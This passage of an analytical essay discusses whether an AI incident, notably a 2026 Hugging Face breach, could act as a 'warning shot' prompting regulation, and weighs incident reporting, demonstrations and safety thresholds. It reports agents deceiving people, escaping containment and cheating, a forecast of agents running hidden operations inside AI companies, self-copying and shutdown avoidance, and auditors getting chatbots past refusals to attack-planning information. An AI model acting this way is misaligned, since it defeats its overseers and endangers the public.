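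The comparison has another weakness. Fabian Schimpf suggested in the replies to Soares that officials may never have believed a warning shot had occurred, because the usual official view was that the virus had spread from animals. Banning laboratory work would make little sense on that view. Rob Bensinger of MIRI answered that governments had also neglected vaccine technology, which protects people wherever a virus comes from. His answer is persuasive, because a belief that the virus came from animals doesn't explain that neglect. But Schimpf's point still matters for AI. Habryka predicted that people would explain away an AI incident too, for instance by saying that one company's chief executive was evil.

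### Responses that miss the danger

An incident can also lead to the wrong policy. Another person who replied to Soares recalled that when physicists warned Western governments about nuclear weapons, the governments hurried to build them. A military that saw an enemy's AI win a battle would probably react the same way.

About two weeks after the Hugging Face breach, Klonick (2026) argued in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that AI companies' self-serving hype was steering regulators towards the wrong fixes, and that the lesson of the breach was not that AI had "gone rogue". Her argument is a problem for advocates who want an incident to sound as frightening as possible, because a frightening description may persuade a legislature to act but mislead it about what to do.

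*If Anyone Builds It* gives an uncomfortable example of preparation succeeding. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with them. Some officials had wanted to do so for years, and the attacks gave them an excuse. The website suggests that politicians could use a small AI disaster in the same way to ban superintelligence, if enough of them already wanted to. But the example also shows that the best-prepared policy may win even when it does not fit the event, and advocates of AI safety will not be the only people with a policy ready, since companies that want federal law to override state law also have a draft.

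### Predictions that the 2026 incidents bear on

Several people have revised their views since July, including Cotra, who writes that she was wrong about the scale of the breach, the agents' communication and their aims. She considers the breach more than halfway from the cheating seen six months earlier to a full AI takeover, judging by how cooperative, ambitious and deceptive the agents were. She expects that within another six months, by about the end of February 2027, leading agents will be able to set up a lasting hidden operation inside an AI company. The breach may be the last clear warning, because later agents could hide their tracks better and companies could cover up what they find.

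*The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a September post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that even a successful warning shot might be "far, far too slow". Its author had put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5–15%, partly because they expected politicians to crack down on AI companies once the danger looked real. The author still expects that, but now thinks the danger could arrive in six months to two years. This moves the doubt from condition 3 to condition 1.

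| Earlier prediction | What 2026 suggests |
|---|---|
| Larsen: less than a 10% chance of a warning shot | Many now think one has happened, which counts against him |
| Hubinger: no warning from deceptive systems | Agents tried to deceive and people caught them, but the agents were not biding their time |
| Shah and Hubinger: the companies are the audience | The companies changed first |
| Soares: governments will not respond adequately | Right about Congress so far; the new Congress has not yet met |
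| *If Anyone Builds It*: warnings are unlikely to be clear | The facts were unusually clear, though their meaning is disputed |

*Alone again facing the possibility of AI takeover*, another September post on the same forum, says the breach was as clear a warning as anyone could reasonably have hoped for at this stage. If that is right, the lack of a federal law is worrying, because advocates cannot blame it on the incident being ambiguous.

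Two other explanations are more hopeful. One is that a warning may need a person to interpret it. In *AI #185*, Mowshowitz writes that people were already beginning to admit their fears when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and that his resignation turned this into an "avalanche". At about the same time, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed an outright ban on superintelligence. The other explanation is that nobody died. The laws on deepfakes and chatbots suggest that legislators respond more readily to identifiable victims. If so, a worse incident would prompt a stronger response.

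### The objection to hoping for harm

That possibility makes the strategy morally awkward. If more suffering would bring better laws, someone who cares about those laws may begin to want the suffering. The people harmed would not have agreed to it, and given the conditions above, their suffering might well achieve nothing.

Advocates of warning-shot strategies can plan for an incident without hoping for one, just as a fire brigade trains for fires and also campaigns for smoke alarms. They meet this standard if they support measures that make an incident less likely, even measures that would prevent the one their plan depends on. They would fail it if they opposed a modest safety rule because it might prevent a useful scandal, or if they caused harm to make a point, which is how Steve Kramer tried to justify the fake Biden calls.

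A subtler temptation for people who think the danger is enormous is to present weak evidence as strong. In November, Dir.bg's *Вашингтон към лидерите на ИИ индустрията*, which relays an Axios report, described growing irritation in Washington with AI executives who predict catastrophe. Even legislators who favoured AI thought the warnings caused needless anxiety, and Senator Bernie Moreno accused Dario Amodei of spreading panic. If officials hear too many warnings, they may ignore one that is justified.

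*If Anyone Builds It* advises against "praying for a minor catastrophe that wakes people up", because a clear one may never come and, if it does, may not have the desired effect. The book calls for governments to act on the evidence they already have.

### Alternatives that need no disaster

Public demonstrations can show what an AI system can do without letting it hurt anyone. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok at the request of Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat. All four refused at first, but within 12 hours each had given information that could help someone plan an attack, according to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings*. Hassan is now planning hearings. OpenAI replied that the auditors had used an older version of ChatGPT. Companies can make that objection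 to almost any published test, because models change faster than auditors can write reports.

Demonstrations may persuade sceptics better than disasters do. In a study that the psychologist Philip Tetlock helped run, people who doubted that AI threatened humanity put the risk at about 0.1%. They said they would raise it to about 1% if evaluators found that an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown, but only to 0.25% after a series of accidents that killed 100,000 people or cost more than $10 billion. They were predicting their own reactions, and real deaths might affect them more than they expected. But the difference makes sense because a test can reveal the ability they doubt, while an accident may have an ordinary cause. Organisers could make a demonstration more persuasive by asking officials beforehand what result would change their minds.

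A developer can set thresholds by deciding in advance which test results will require which safeguards. In May 2025, without waiting for an accident, Anthropic put stricter protections on its Claude Opus 4 model because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons. Thresholds also counter the tendency to compare each new model only with the last one. But a company that writes its own rules can change them. OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Legal thresholds, such as the amount of computation at which the EU AI Act's stricter duties begin, are harder to escape.

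**Incident reporting.** Investigators study every aeroplane crash, and *If Anyone Builds It* credits this with keeping fatal accidents below one in 20 million flight hours. Mandatory reports could do something similar for AI by giving regulators a record of many small failures that they can act on. They would also make it harder for a company to conceal a warning shot. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* suggests that the public might never have learned of the July breach if Hugging Face had not disclosed it.

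The comparison with aviation is limited because engineers can usually trace a crash to a part or a procedure, while AI developers often cannot explain why a model misbehaved. They can retrain the model until the behaviour becomes rare, but that does not show them what to change in the next one.

A badly written duty to report can also miss the most informative incidents. The AI Kill Switch Act would give companies 15 days to report an incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the duty covers only systems offered to other people or companies, and only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill was written in response to the Hugging Face breach but might not have required a report of it, because the breach began during a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

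Dir.bg describes a dispute over Anthropic's proposed bill, which defines a "catastrophic incident" as one that kills at least 50 people. Nobody died in the Hugging Face breach, so a reporting duty that began at that level would not have covered it either. Anthropic says it is helping the administration's Super Intelligence Force design a separate reporting system. That system's value as an early warning will depend largely on whether it covers near misses and accidents during testing.
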